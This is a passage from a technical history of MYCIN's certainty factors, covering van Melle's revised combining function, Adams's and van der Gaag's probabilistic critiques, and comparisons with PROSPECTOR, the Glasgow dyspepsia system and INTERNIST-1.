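The 1975 paper omits the threshold, which the combining functions do not need. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes it as a practical way to reduce the search and gives two reasons for it. Without a threshold, the program would go on to test a rule's remaining conditions even if support for the first was very weak, perhaps asking the physician a series of new questions. The answers would hardly matter, because the premise could be no more certain than its weakest condition, and the rule could then contribute no more than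 0.2 to its conclusion.

The second reason holds only when rules are considered one at a time. Five rules with a strength of 1 and premises at exactly 0.2 would each contribute 0.2, which the first combining function would merge into 0.67. With the threshold, they contribute nothing. The threshold also makes the result jump. With a rule of strength 0.8, a premise at 0.21 yields 0.17, while a premise at 0.20 yields 0. Project members later asked whether rules should be able to set their own thresholds, but nobody implemented the idea.

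In the early 1980s Jerry Wallis, who was modelling chains of causes with rules at Stanford, used the cutoff of 0.2 to decide when to stop searching. Suppose that A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, with strengths of 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7. Even if B were certain, the certainty of E along this path could be at most 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or just under 0.2, so the program need not ask about A if it is only trying to establish E. But it may later need C for a different conclusion through a stronger rule, and must not then assume that it has already investigated C properly. Wallis proposed storing with each value a measure of how thoroughly the program had searched for it.

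### Simulated patients and dependent findings

Shortliffe and Buchanan treated their combining functions as approximations and tested how accurate they were. They generated data for several hundred artificial patients, so they knew all the probabilities and could use the original definition to compute the correct certainty factor for any set of findings. They then compared this value with the one that the combining functions produced from the separate findings.

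As one would expect, the two values differed most where the findings were strongly interrelated or where the functions had combined many of them. If a finding with a certainty factor of 0.5 enters the program under several names, its true value is still 0.5, but the first function gives 0.75 for two copies, 0.875 for three and 0.94 for four, so the error grows with each copy. The simulation measured this kind of error for invented patients, whose findings were as closely related as the data happened to make them. MYCIN's accuracy depended on how closely findings are related in actual infections, which the simulation could not show.

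Shortliffe and Buchanan acknowledged that interrelated evidence caused the same difficulty for certainty factors as for Bayes' theorem. They adopted the remedy that careful users of the theorem already applied, insisting that "dependent pieces of evidence be grouped into single rather than multiple rules", as in the *Streptococcus* rule. Shortliffe's dissertation also called for checking each new rule against the existing ones, partly to find any rule whose premise contained the whole premise of another. When such a rule succeeded, the other would too, and the shared findings would count twice.

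Clancey, who worked on the project, admitted in his March 1976 memo in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that he had read about these restrictions several times in the past year without appreciating them. He understood the problem only when he made up three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain supports rain with strength 0.1, the fact that it is summer counts against rain with strength 0.9, and a cloudy sky supports rain with strength 0.1. Each rule seemed right to him on its own. When all three apply, MB is 0.19 and MD is 0.9, so the certainty factor is −0.71. Clancey himself rated the three facts together at +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more to him in summer, when he expects neither, than in winter.

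Clancey concluded that the three facts belonged in one rule. He also stated that, before leaving rules separate, an expert must consider the combined premises of every set of rules that could succeed together and check that the certainty factor they would assign matches the one the combining function gives. This test is right but laborious, because ten rules about one hypothesis can succeed together in up to 1,013 combinations of two or more, about as many as the joint probabilities that the team had hoped to avoid collecting.

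Yu's meningitis rules had prompted the memo. Many had strengths below 0.2, too low for any one of them to make its conclusion count as known, and Yu relied on the combining function to add them up. Clancey asked how evidence too weak to support a conclusion could still be definite enough to sort into classes of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. In the program, the classes differ in how many rules it takes to pass the 0.2 threshold, which is five at 0.05, three at 0.10 and two at 0.15. But this makes the numbers a kind of voting scheme, in which an expert who chooses 0.05 over 0.10 is deciding how many other rules must agree.

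Clancey was more concerned that such fragments might add up to a case that made no medical sense. A physician who saw six of them together might ask why the patient had received a particular drug, instead of concluding that the infection was a fungus. Yu answered that he had kept the premises apart because he believed they were independent, and because separate rules covered subtle clinical situations that larger ones would miss. The exchange did not settle whether the premises were independent, which would have required either data on meningitis patients or the long series of judgements Clancey had described.

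### Many weak rules

The first combining function let many weak rules add up to a high certainty factor. Yu's method relied on this property, but it could also cause trouble. If n rules of equal strength c support a hypothesis, the function gives 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. Four rules of strength 0.5 reach 0.94, and seven of strength 0.3 reach 0.92. Even at strength 0.1, ten rules reach 0.65 and 22 pass 0.9. Mitch Model first pointed out the problem to the team while considering certainty factors for HASP/SIAP, a program that interpreted sonar signals.

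*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* lists the rapid approach to 1 as a limitation and suggests that some applications would need a factor to damp it. The team never built one and reports that the problem did not become serious for infectious diseases. A rapid approach to 1 can be correct, because probability theory also turns enough weak evidence into near certainty. Ten conditionally independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, together multiply the odds of a hypothesis by 1,024. The formula becomes a problem when the ten findings are largely the same finding, but a damping factor would weaken separate and repeated evidence alike.

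MYCIN's notation made it easy to count related findings separately. A premise could not consist simply of alternatives joined by "or", so an expert who wanted to say "if A or B or C, conclude D with strength 0.6" normally had to write three rules. If only one alternative is true, the result is still 0.6. If all three are true, the rules combine to give 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94 instead of the 0.6 the expert intended.

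Carli Scott, a member of the project, found a way round the restriction. A premise could be a list of conditions joined by "and", and a condition could contain alternatives, so the list could consist of the single condition "A or B or C". The program then multiplied the maximum of the three certainties by the strength of the rule. If the certainties of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and the rule's strength is 0.6, Scott's version gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The three separate rules for A, B and C contribute 0.54, 0.30 and 0.24, which combine to 0.76.

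Which answer is better depends on what the expert meant. If A, B and C are three signs of the same underlying condition, seeing all of them may add little to seeing one, and the single rule is more accurate. If each sign adds new evidence, the separate rules are more accurate. The sentence with "or" could mean either. The team thought the difference would seldom matter in practice and never changed the program to allow such premises directly, although the change would have been easy. Still, the two versions look equivalent to anyone used to ordinary logic, and an expert who split a rule only to satisfy the notation could raise its effect by more than half.

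### Van Melle's revision

The first function also worked poorly when strong evidence conflicted. Suppose eight or nine rules support a hypothesis with strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, giving a combined MB of about 0.999. If one rule of strength 0.8 counts against it, the certainty factor is 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199. This is just below the threshold, so MYCIN would treat the hypothesis as not known. More supporting rules would barely help, because MB is already close to its maximum.

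The team found this counterintuitive, and it occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions. Van Melle changed the function, partly for this reason and partly to avoid storing two measures for every hypothesis. From about 1977 his version was standard in MYCIN and in the systems that others built with EMYCIN, which was the MYCIN program without its medical knowledge. It works directly on two certainty factors, X and Y:

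If both are positive: X + Y × (1 − X)

If both are negative: X + Y × (1 + X)

If they have opposite signs: (X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

The vertical bars denote absolute value. The first two lines give the same results as before, so the 1977 function differs from the 1975 function only for conflicting evidence, where it divides the old difference by a number less than 1. This moves the result away from zero.

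| Combined support | Opposing rule | 1975 function | 1977 function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | −0.1 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | −0.8 | 0.199 | about 0.99 |

The change is small in the first row, where the opposing rule is weak, but in the last row it reverses the program's conclusion. The order of the rules no longer matters, even though the program keeps only one number. If the rule of −0.1 comes between the rules of 0.3 and 0.2, the running total goes from 0.3 to 0.22 and then to 0.38, as in the table. Proof also overrides other evidence without a special provision, since a factor of 1 combined with −0.8 gives 0.2/0.2 = 1. Only the combination of 1 and −1 has no value, because the formula then divides by zero. Shortliffe and Buchanan had already declared that case contradictory.

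Van Melle had to change the definition of a certainty factor to match. In place of MB − MD it became:

CF = (MB − MD) / (1 − the smaller of MB and MD)

For a single finding, either MB or MD is zero, so the two definitions agree and the experts' rules could stay as they were. Van Melle introduced the new denominator to make the program behave more sensibly when totals conflicted, and did not derive it from the probabilities in the original definition.

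The 1977 revision made well-supported hypotheses much harder to overturn. If the certainty factor starts at 0.999, one opposing rule of strength 0.8 lowers it to about 0.99, a second to 0.975, a third to 0.875 and a fourth to 0.375. Only the fifth makes it negative. This is sensible if the nine supporting rules are separate reasons. If they mostly restate two or three findings, the 0.999 was inflated to begin with, and the 1977 function lets it outweigh contrary evidence that the 1975 function would have given too much weight.

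The new function does not help with Clancey's umbrella example either. The three rules gave −0.71 under the old function and give −0.71/0.81, or about −0.88, under the new one, which is further from his judgement of +0.5.

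## Adams's probability analysis and the Stanford reply, 1976 to 1984

Shortliffe and Buchanan had chosen their combining functions because the results looked reasonable. J. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital's Laboratory of Computer Science, asked what would have to be true of patients and findings for the functions to be correct. In 1976 he showed that the function for merging rules follows from ordinary probability theory if the findings are independent in two ways. He also argued that these conditions restrict the numbers an expert can consistently assign, a restriction Shortliffe and Buchanan had not mentioned.

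### Deriving the rule for accumulated evidence

Adams started from a finite population in which every probability is a ratio of two counts. In this setting Bayes' theorem takes a compact form:

P(h|e) / P(h) = P(e|h) / P(e)

The left side is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the probability of h. The measure of disbelief (MD) is the fraction of belief that unfavourable evidence removes, so 1 − MD is the fraction that survives, which is this same factor. For favourable evidence, the measure of belief (MB) works the same way on not-h. The 1975 definitions therefore become:

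1 − MD[h,e] = P(e|h) / P(e) if e counts against h

1 − MB[h,e] = P(e|not-h) / P(e) if e favours h

Now take two findings that both count against h, and suppose that they are independent in the whole population and also among the cases with h. The probabilities on the right then split into products:

1 − MD[h, e₁ and e₂] = (P(e₁|h) / P(e₁)) × (P(e₂|h) / P(e₂)) = (1 − MD[h,e₁]) × (1 − MD[h,e₂])

Multiplying out the brackets gives MD[h,e₁] + MD[h,e₂] × (1 − MD[h,e₁]), which is MYCIN's function. The derivation for favourable findings is the same, with not-h in place of h. It assumes that those findings are independent both in the whole population and among the cases without h.

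The Dutch computer scientist Linda van der Gaag checked the proof in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory* (1988) and added a condition that Adams had left out: the two findings must both support h or both count against it. If a finding counts against h, MB is 0 and 1 − MB is 1, but the ratio P(e|not-h)/P(e) is greater than 1, so the equation fails.

The derivation accounts for the 0.75 in the invented hospital, where each of two findings occurs in 60 of the 200 streptococci and 40 of the 800 other organisms. Each finding therefore occurs in 100 of the 1,000 organisms, so if the findings are independent in the whole population, 10 organisms show both. If they are also independent among the 800 other organisms, 5% of 5% of those, or 2, show both. The remaining 8 must be streptococci. The probability of *Streptococcus* given both findings is then 0.8, and the certainty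 factor is 0.75.

The figure of 8 is suspiciously low, though. Each finding occurs in 30% of the streptococci, so one would expect 18 of them to show both by chance. MYCIN's answer is right only if the two findings occur together less often than chance among streptococci. The low figure comes from assuming that the findings are independent in the whole population. Two findings that are each more common with h than without it will usually occur together more often than chance in a mixed population, because the cases of h supply a large share of both.

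### What independence rules out

Adams worked out the price of independence for findings that are independent in the whole population and among the cases with h. Each finding then multiplies the probability of h by its own factor:

P(h|e₁ and e₂) / P(h) = (P(h|e₁) / P(h)) × (P(h|e₂) / P(h))

No probability can exceed 1, so the product of the two factors cannot exceed 1/P(h). In the invented hospital, where P(h) is 0.2, that limit is 5. The stain, shape and growth pattern together raise the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.2 to 0.76, a factor of 3.8, so any further finding can raise it by a factor of at most 1.32. By itself, such a finding could raise the probability from 0.2 to at most about 0.26, so its MB is at most about 0.08.

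In Adams's example, the prior is 1/11 and the first finding has an MB of 0.7. That finding raises the probability to 8/11, a factor of 8, so the second can multiply it by at most 11/8. The second MB can therefore be at most 0.0375. The paper prints 0.035, apparently an arithmetic slip. An expert who rated the two findings at 0.7 and 0.2 would have contradicted the independence assumptions, and nothing in either rule would have shown the contradiction.

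Conclusive evidence is the extreme case. If e₁ proves h, it raises the probability of h by the full factor of 1/P(h), so e₂ must leave the probability of h unchanged. No other independent finding can then have any diagnostic value, even in patients who do not have the conclusive one. This is plainly wrong for most of medicine, since a culture that proves an infection does not make fever worthless as a sign of it. Adams credits Homer Warner and colleagues with noticing this special case in 1961.

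Adams's limit on favourable findings comes from assuming independence given h, but MYCIN's function for favourable findings needs independence given not-h. When findings are independent given not-h, two with an MB of 0.5 can coexist in the hospital, as the 8 streptococci and 2 other organisms show. So can findings with any other pair of MB values, if the findings are rare enough. Adams's limit therefore applies to MYCIN only if the findings are also independent given h.

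That extra assumption is a natural one, and the naive Bayes model makes it for every disease. But combining it with the other two has drastic consequences. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of the two findings given h, and b₁ and b₂ their probabilities given not-h. If the findings are independent given h and given not-h, then:

P(e₁ and e₂) = P(h) × a₁a₂ + P(not-h) × b₁b₂

Subtracting P(e₁) × P(e₂) and collecting terms gives:

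P(e₁ and e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂) = P(h) × P(not-h) × (a₁ − b₁) × (a₂ − b₂)

Independence in the whole population makes the left side 0. Unless h was already certain or impossible, a₁ must then equal b₁ or a₂ must equal b₂. A finding that is equally common with and without h has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is irrelevant to h, so at most one of the two findings can be relevant. In the hospital, both differences are 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the right side is 0.01. Conditionally independent findings would occur together in 20 organisms, instead of the 10 expected under independence in the whole population. Van der Gaag concluded that the three assumptions together make the model applicable only in trivial situations.

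A program that weighs three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses, one of which must be true, can run into the same problem without assuming that findings are independent in the whole population. Pednault, Zucker and Muresan argued in 1981 that if findings are independent given each of these hypotheses and given its negation, no finding can change any probability. The philosopher Clark Glymour found a counterexample. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, then showed that the two kinds of conditional independence together imply independence in the whole population, and that each hypothesis can therefore have at most one relevant finding.

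Johnson illustrates this with four equally likely hypotheses. One finding lowers the probability of the first from 1/4 to 1/6 and raises that of the second to 1/3, but leaves the other two unchanged. Another finding does the same to the third and fourth hypotheses and leaves the first two unchanged. Together the findings can change all four probabilities, but evidence never accumulates on any one hypothesis, as it must in a program like MYCIN.

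Johnson blamed the assumption that pieces of evidence are independent given not-h, that is, when the hypothesis is false. MYCIN's function for combining favourable evidence requires this assumption. If the hypothesis is *Streptococcus*, not-h covers several other species. Even if stain and shape varied independently within each species, a gram-negative stain would make *E. coli*, and therefore a rod shape, more likely among the remaining organisms.

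Bayesian diagnostic programs generally avoided this problem. Adams pointed out that most workers in the field assumed findings were independent within each disease but not in the population as a whole, so a second finding could still count as further evidence.

### Conflicting findings and rankings

Adams could reproduce MYCIN's separate totals for favourable findings (MB) and unfavourable findings (MD) from probability theory. MYCIN departed from the theory when it subtracted MD from MB. Probability theory can estimate a single posterior from both groups of findings, and MB minus MD does not generally equal the certainty factor for that posterior.

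The finding that raises the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.2 to 0.76 has a likelihood ratio of about 12.7, and another that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05 has a ratio of about 0.21. If the findings are conditionally independent given h and given not-h, together they multiply the odds by 2.67 and raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.4. By the original definition, that is a certainty factor of 0.25. MYCIN's first function gives 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, and van Melle's revision gives about −0.17. Both values indicate slight evidence against the hypothesis, although its probability has doubled.

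Adams also objected to using certainty factors to rank hypotheses, because the less probable hypothesis can receive the higher factor. In his example, a hypothesis whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 scores higher than one whose probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9. These would have to be two conditions that a patient can have together, not two candidate identities for one organism, because the posteriors add up to more than 1. But the same reversal can happen between organisms. If the evidence raises the probability of one organism from 0.40 to 0.50 and that of a rarer one from 0.05 to 0.40, their certainty factors are about 0.17 and 0.37, so the less probable organism ranks higher.

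Adams noted that equal priors would prevent such reversals, because the hypothesis with the higher posterior would then also have the higher certainty factor. But hospital organisms are not equally common. A program that stored the priors could also have avoided the reversals by converting each certainty factor back into a posterior before ranking the organisms, although this would not have made the findings independent.

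### Compound premises and chains of rules

Adams rejected the minimum as a general rule for "and" and the maximum as a general rule for "or" because they fail when two statements exclude each other, such as "the organism is *Streptococcus*" and "the organism is *Staphylococcus*". He could derive a rule for "and" only with strong assumptions about the statements' independence, and he found no compact expression for "or".

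He doubted that these functions mattered much in MYCIN. Van der Gaag disagreed because the program needed them for every rule whose premise had more than one condition, and most premises had several. She also tested a proposal by Wise and Henrion that the functions assume the greatest possible overlap, so that the less probable statement is true only when the more probable one is. Under that assumption, the minimum is correct for ordinary probabilities, but it can still be wrong for certainty factors because the less probable statement may have gained more support.

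For example, every *Streptococcus* is gram-positive. If some evidence raises the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.2 to 0.6 and that of a gram-positive organism from 0.5 to 0.7, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.4. "*Streptococcus* and gram-positive" means the same as "*Streptococcus*" and should also get 0.5, but taking the minimum of the two factors gives it 0.4. Van der Gaag did not think any natural set of assumptions would justify these functions.

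Adams made the same complaint about chains of rules, but he was mistaken. When evidence e supports an intermediate conclusion i, and i supports h, MYCIN multiplies the two strengths. Adams first considered the corresponding formula for probabilities, P(h|e) = P(h|i) × P(i|e), which is false in general but true if every case of h is a case of i and every case of i shows e. He then said that neither this nesting nor any other natural set of assumptions would justify MYCIN's product of certainty factors.

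Van der Gaag proved that nesting justifies multiplying the certainty factors. Suppose that h, i and e have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Then P(h|i) is 0.5, so the certainty factor of h given i is 0.4/0.9. P(i|e) is also 0.5, so the certainty factor of i given e is 0.3/0.8. Their product is 1/6. Calculating the certainty factor of h directly from e gives the same result, because e raises the probability of h from 0.1 to 0.25, and 0.15/0.9 is 1/6. The nesting corresponds to a program that narrows its search at each step, from a broad class of organisms to a family and then to a species.

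Nesting is not even necessary. If e bears on h only through i, then learning e changes the probability of h by

P(h|e) − P(h) = (P(h|i) − P(h)) × (P(i|e) − P(i)) / (1 − P(i))

When e favours i and i favours h, dividing both sides by 1 − P(h) gives MYCIN's product. This is why the multiplication worked in the invented hospital when the laboratory was unsure of its report. The condition is strict, since a laboratory report may contain other information about the organism, but it is a natural assumption about a chain of reasoning. The chaining rule is therefore better justified than Adams believed, at least for favourable evidence.

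### The memo of January 1976

Shortliffe had noted some of these problems in a long internal memo at Stanford in January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared. Dana Ludwig, a medical student who had studied certainty factors as a summer project, helped with the analysis. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the project's 1984 account, says the memo outlined five alternative models. Shortliffe argued for careful consideration of one that would use the prior probability of each hypothesis as well as the certainty factors on the rules.

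*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints a later memo by Clancey that records some of the reasoning. Shortliffe had stated that the combining functions would agree with probability theory only if premises were independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. He had also assumed independence in the whole population, and saw that this would have to hold for all rules about a clinical parameter, regardless of which value they supported. For example, rules for *Streptococcus* and rules for *E. coli* both concerned an organism's identity, so their premises would have to be independent of one another too. Shortliffe remarked that Bayesians generally avoided this assumption, and he suspected that MYCIN's rules violated it in several places.

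These are the same three assumptions that together allow at most one relevant finding. The surviving passages do not state that conclusion and describe dependent premises as faults to look for in the rules. The algebra implies that even a perfect set of rules could not satisfy all three assumptions and still let evidence accumulate.

The group expected to replace the model. In February 1976, Buchanan wrote to his colleagues that he was uneasy about the certainty factor model, "which we all know needs improving". A visiting student from France had begun improving it but would not be able to finish. Buchanan did not want Yu's meningitis rules to depend on one combining mechanism, and he expected no difficulty converting the existing numbers once a better model was ready.

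Nobody implemented any of the five models. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this partly to a lack of time, but mainly to the fact that MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Some members also preferred a method with one number per rule to a theoretically sounder one that needed two or more. The proposals resembled the method that the mineral-exploration program PROSPECTOR adopted at about the same time.

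The objection about extra numbers seems weaker for the model that Shortliffe favoured. Each hypothesis needs only one prior, so ten rules about one organism would have required one additional number. Hospital laboratories could have estimated the priors of common organisms from their records. Priors for intermediate conclusions, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, would have been harder to estimate, and experts would have had to supply many of them by judgement.

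*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman 2013), written in the mid-1980s, discusses what is apparently the same memo under the title *Certainty Factors: A Re-evaluation*. Heckerman attributes the memo's proposals to Shortliffe and three of PROSPECTOR's designers, Duda, Hart and Nilsson. He reports that they admitted gaining no significant new insight into the model, and that none of their alternative interpretations met his criteria for a probabilistic reading of certainty factors.

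### The published defence

Buchanan and Shortliffe reprinted Adams's analysis in their 1984 book and largely accepted it. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* they agreed that he had identified the assumptions behind the probabilistic definitions. They also agreed that the model's limitations might do serious harm in other fields, but argued that these had done little harm in MYCIN.

Buchanan and Shortliffe answered the ranking objection by arguing that MYCIN did not have to choose a single best diagnosis. It listed the possible organisms by certainty factor, cut the list at the largest gap, and looked for treatment that would cover the organisms above it, so the order of those organisms made little difference. They conceded that there would have been more reason for doubt if the program had been required to name the single best hypothesis.

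This answers the objection only when the reversal happens within the leading group. In the earlier example, the organism with a 50% probability had a certainty factor of 0.17, and the one with a 40% probability had a certainty factor of 0.37. If the largest gap in certainty factors fell between them, the program would drop the more probable organism and keep the less probable one. The patient might still get the right treatment, since one antibiotic often works against several organisms, but that would not show that the ranking was sound.

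Adams himself thought MYCIN probably escaped the difficulties because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he expected the model to do worse in many other fields. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that Clancey examined the program and found that the chains were indeed short. A premise often passed on a certainty of 1, so multiplying by it changed nothing. Clancey also found that a single rule was often responsible for a conclusion, so the program needed the function that merges rules only for a few key parameters.

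The last observation matters more than the length of the chains, because the independence assumptions that are hardest to justify are those used to combine rules. It offers the least protection when many weak findings bear on the same organism, as in Yu's meningitis rules.

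## Other early methods of scoring evidence, 1976 to 1984

Like MYCIN, other programs of the period had to judge several findings together using experts' ratings of individual findings. PROSPECTOR, a mineral-exploration program, and the Glasgow dyspepsia system, for patients with indigestion, both used likelihood ratios. INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, added up scores. In 1984 two Stanford researchers worked out how MYCIN would behave under Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets some belief stay uncommitted.

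The invented hospital, where 200 of 1,000 organisms are streptococci, can be used to compare the methods. Two favourable findings each occur in 60 of the streptococci and 40 of the other organisms, as before. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.05 = 6 and a certainty factor of 0.5. An unfavourable finding occurs in 10 of the streptococci and 240 of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 1/6. By itself it lowers the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.2 to 0.04, which gives it a certainty factor of −0.8.

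Suppose the findings are conditionally independent given h and given not-h. As before, the two favourable findings raise the probability to 0.9, a certainty factor of 0.875, while MYCIN gives 0.75. One favourable and one unfavourable finding cancel and leave the probability at 0.2, so the factor should be 0, but MYCIN's 1977 function gives −0.6.

### PROSPECTOR's two likelihood ratios

*Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976) set out the method that PROSPECTOR used. Each rule had two likelihood ratios, one for when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent. For the *Streptococcus* rule, the first would be 12.7, as calculated earlier. The second would be about 0.054, which is the probability of not seeing the three findings in a streptococcus (0.05) divided by the same probability for other organisms (0.925). With this second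 ratio, PROSPECTOR could count the absence of the findings against *Streptococcus*, which a single MYCIN rule could not do.

PROSPECTOR multiplied the prior odds by the likelihood ratio for each finding. For the two favourable findings, this gives odds of 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9, or a probability of 0.9. For the conflicting pair, it gives odds of 0.25 × 6 × 1/6 = 0.25, or a probability of 0.2. Both probabilities are correct because the example satisfies the method's independence assumption.

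Uncertain evidence was harder to handle. Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, a paper that dates from the 1980s, give the formula. If new information changes the probability of the evidence from P(e) to p, the new probability of h is:

P(h) + (P(h|e) − P(h)) × (p − P(e)) / (1 − P(e)) if p is at least P(e)

P(h|not-e) + (P(h) − P(h|not-e)) × p / P(e) if p is below P(e)

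On a graph, this is two straight segments that meet at the point (P(e), P(h)), given by the prior probabilities. In the hospital, P(e) for the three *Streptococcus* findings is 0.25. If a laboratory report raises it to 0.7, the probability of *Streptococcus* becomes 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.45/0.75 = 0.536, the same as in the earlier calculation. PROSPECTOR then divided the new odds by the prior odds to get an "effective likelihood ratio", here about 4.6, which it could multiply by the ratios from other rules.

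The two segments were there because the experts' numbers did not agree with one another. The prior probability of a hypothesis must satisfy

P(h) = P(h|e) × P(e) + P(h|not-e) × P(not-e)

so anyone who has stated P(h) and the two likelihood ratios has already fixed P(e). PROSPECTOR nevertheless asked for the priors separately and, as Heckerman reports, experts often gave inconsistent ones. Suppose an expert gives the correct prior and ratios for *Streptococcus* but guesses that 40% of organisms show the findings, instead of 25%. The right-hand side then comes to 0.76 × 0.4 + 0.013 × 0.6, or about 0.31. A program that followed it would raise the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.2 to 0.31 before anyone had looked at the patient.

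PROSPECTOR avoided this by bending the line so that it passed through the point given by the expert's values of P(e) and P(h). If the numbers are consistent, the two segments form a single straight line and the result agrees with probability theory. Otherwise, no set of probabilities fits them all, and the formula is a compromise that Heckerman calls non-Bayesian. With the expert's guess of 40%, the laboratory report would raise the probability of *Streptococcus* to 0.48 instead of 0.536. Duda and his colleagues treated such conflicts as normal, and in their abstract they highlight the modifications needed for the inconsistencies "usually found in collections of subjective statements".

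In a chain of favourable evidence, PROSPECTOR's compromise performed the same calculation as MYCIN. Subtracting P(h) from the first line of PROSPECTOR's formula and dividing by 1 − P(h) gives the certainty factor of h given e multiplied by the certainty factor of e given the report, both by the original definition. This is MYCIN's rule for chains. With the expert's guess of 40%, for example, the factors are 0.7 and 0.5, and their product of 0.35 corresponds to the same rise from 0.2 to 0.48. The programs differed when a report made the evidence less likely than before, since PROSPECTOR then lowered the probability of the hypothesis and MYCIN did not. Both programs used the minimum for conditions joined by "and" and the maximum for "or".

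*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* credits PROSPECTOR with avoiding the rapid rise of MYCIN's certainty factors toward 1, because likelihood ratios have no upper limit. But the probability calculated from them still has a limit of 1, and redundant findings push it too high, as they did in MYCIN.

In *INFERNO*, a study of inference methods for the RAND Corporation, Quinlan (1982) praised Duda and his colleagues for stating their assumptions explicitly but criticized their independence assumption. He took an argument by Pednault, Zucker and Muresan, which Johnson later corrected, to show that this assumption must be false. He also noted a remedy that Judea Pearl had just published. It replaces the separate true-or-false hypotheses with one variable, such as the organism's identity, that has several values, and assumes independence only given each value.

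Duda had noticed a further connection to MYCIN in a 1975 technical report, which Heckerman describes. If L is the likelihood ratio, the quantity

C = (L − 1) / (L + 1)

runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 for irrelevant evidence. Multiplying two likelihood ratios has the same effect as combining their values of C by this formula:

(C₁ + C₂) / (1 + C₁ × C₂)

Each favourable finding in the hospital has a C of 5/7, or 0.71. Two of them combine to 35/37, or 0.946, while MYCIN's function would give 0.918. The unfavourable finding has a C of −0.71, so combining it with a favourable one gives 0 under either formula.

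Duda considered his formula an approximation to MYCIN's. The two formulas combine numbers in a similar way, but the numbers themselves differ. The original definition of certainty factors gives the favourable finding 0.5 and the unfavourable one −0.8, although they are equally strong in opposite directions. MYCIN's answer of −0.6 for the conflicting pair therefore comes mainly from how the definition scales the two findings. Heckerman later used the connection with likelihood ratios to redefine certainty factors.

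### Weight of evidence and the Glasgow system

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is older than any of these programs. According to Horvitz and Heckerman, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed it in 1878 and called it the "weight of evidence", because such quantities can be added like weights on a scale. Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good, and the artificial intelligence researchers Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge arrived at it independently. In 1960 Good showed that it satisfies a slightly modified version of the conditions Popper had set for corroboration, his measure of change in belief. The philosophers Shortliffe and Buchanan had been reading were therefore close to a measure that would have suited MYCIN.

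In 1984, David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones described the Glasgow dyspepsia system, which added up weights of evidence. Horvitz and Heckerman name it as one of the few programs that had correctly used a well-understood measure of change in belief. With natural logarithms, each favourable finding in the hospital weighs 1.79 and the unfavourable one weighs −1.79. The prior odds of 1 to 4 have a logarithm of −1.39. Two favourable findings give −1.39 + 1.79 + 1.79 = 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and a probability of 0.9. The weights of a favourable and an unfavourable finding add up to 0, which leaves the odds at 1 to 4.

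This is PROSPECTOR's multiplication in another form, but it is easier to follow. The Glasgow system showed the weight of each finding, so a physician could see which findings had determined its conclusion. MYCIN's builders had wanted a single number per rule that an expert could judge separately and a program could display. A weight of evidence nearly provides this. Unlike a certainty factor, it does not change when the test is used in a hospital where streptococci are rarer, as long as the mix of other organisms stays the same. However, it needs a second number if the absence of the finding is also informative, and it still counts related findings twice.

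It also needs a prior for every hypothesis, which MYCIN did not. Grosof (2013), in *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability*, written in the mid-1980s, argues that this difference is smaller than it seems, because a prior can enter the sum as one more piece of evidence, like the −1.39 above. Leaving it out gives it a weight of 0, which amounts to assuming even odds. In the hospital example, that would raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.97. Grosof's argument answers the objection that priors require special machinery, but somebody still has to estimate them.

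### INTERNIST-1 and the addition of beliefs

INTERNIST-1 covered about 600 diseases. For each disease and each finding it could cause, an expert supplied an "evoking strength" from 0 to 5, which in effect rated how strongly to consider the disease in a patient with that finding. In the definitions Horvitz and Heckerman quote, 1 meant that the disease was a rare or unusual cause of the finding, 3 that it was the most common cause but not the overwhelming one, and 5 that the finding alone established the disease. Harry Pople, one of the program's creators, described evoking strengths as "somewhat analogous" to posterior probabilities.

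The program then scored each disease partly by adding the evoking strengths of the patient's findings. Addition is correct for weights of evidence but not for posterior probabilities, because a posterior already includes how common the disease is. Adding the posteriors for five findings counts the disease's frequency five times.

In a ward where 60% of the patients had the same disease, and fatigue and poor appetite were equally frequent in every disease, neither finding would help to distinguish between diagnoses. Yet the common disease would be the most common cause of both, so each would have an evoking strength of 3, and together they would add 6 to its score. For a rare disease, the score would be too low instead of too high. INTERNIST-1's scale cannot be converted exactly into probabilities, but the same mistake can be made with the two favourable findings in the hospital example. Each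 leads to a posterior of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Adding the logarithms of these odds gives combined odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.9, because the low prior is counted twice.

Horvitz and Heckerman therefore argue that INTERNIST-1 has the same confusion between belief and change in belief as MYCIN. Their formal objection to MYCIN also applies here, since INTERNIST-1 kept a finding's number fixed whatever else was known. They attribute the confusion partly to books on probability, which usually concentrate on absolute belief and so left measures of change obscure.

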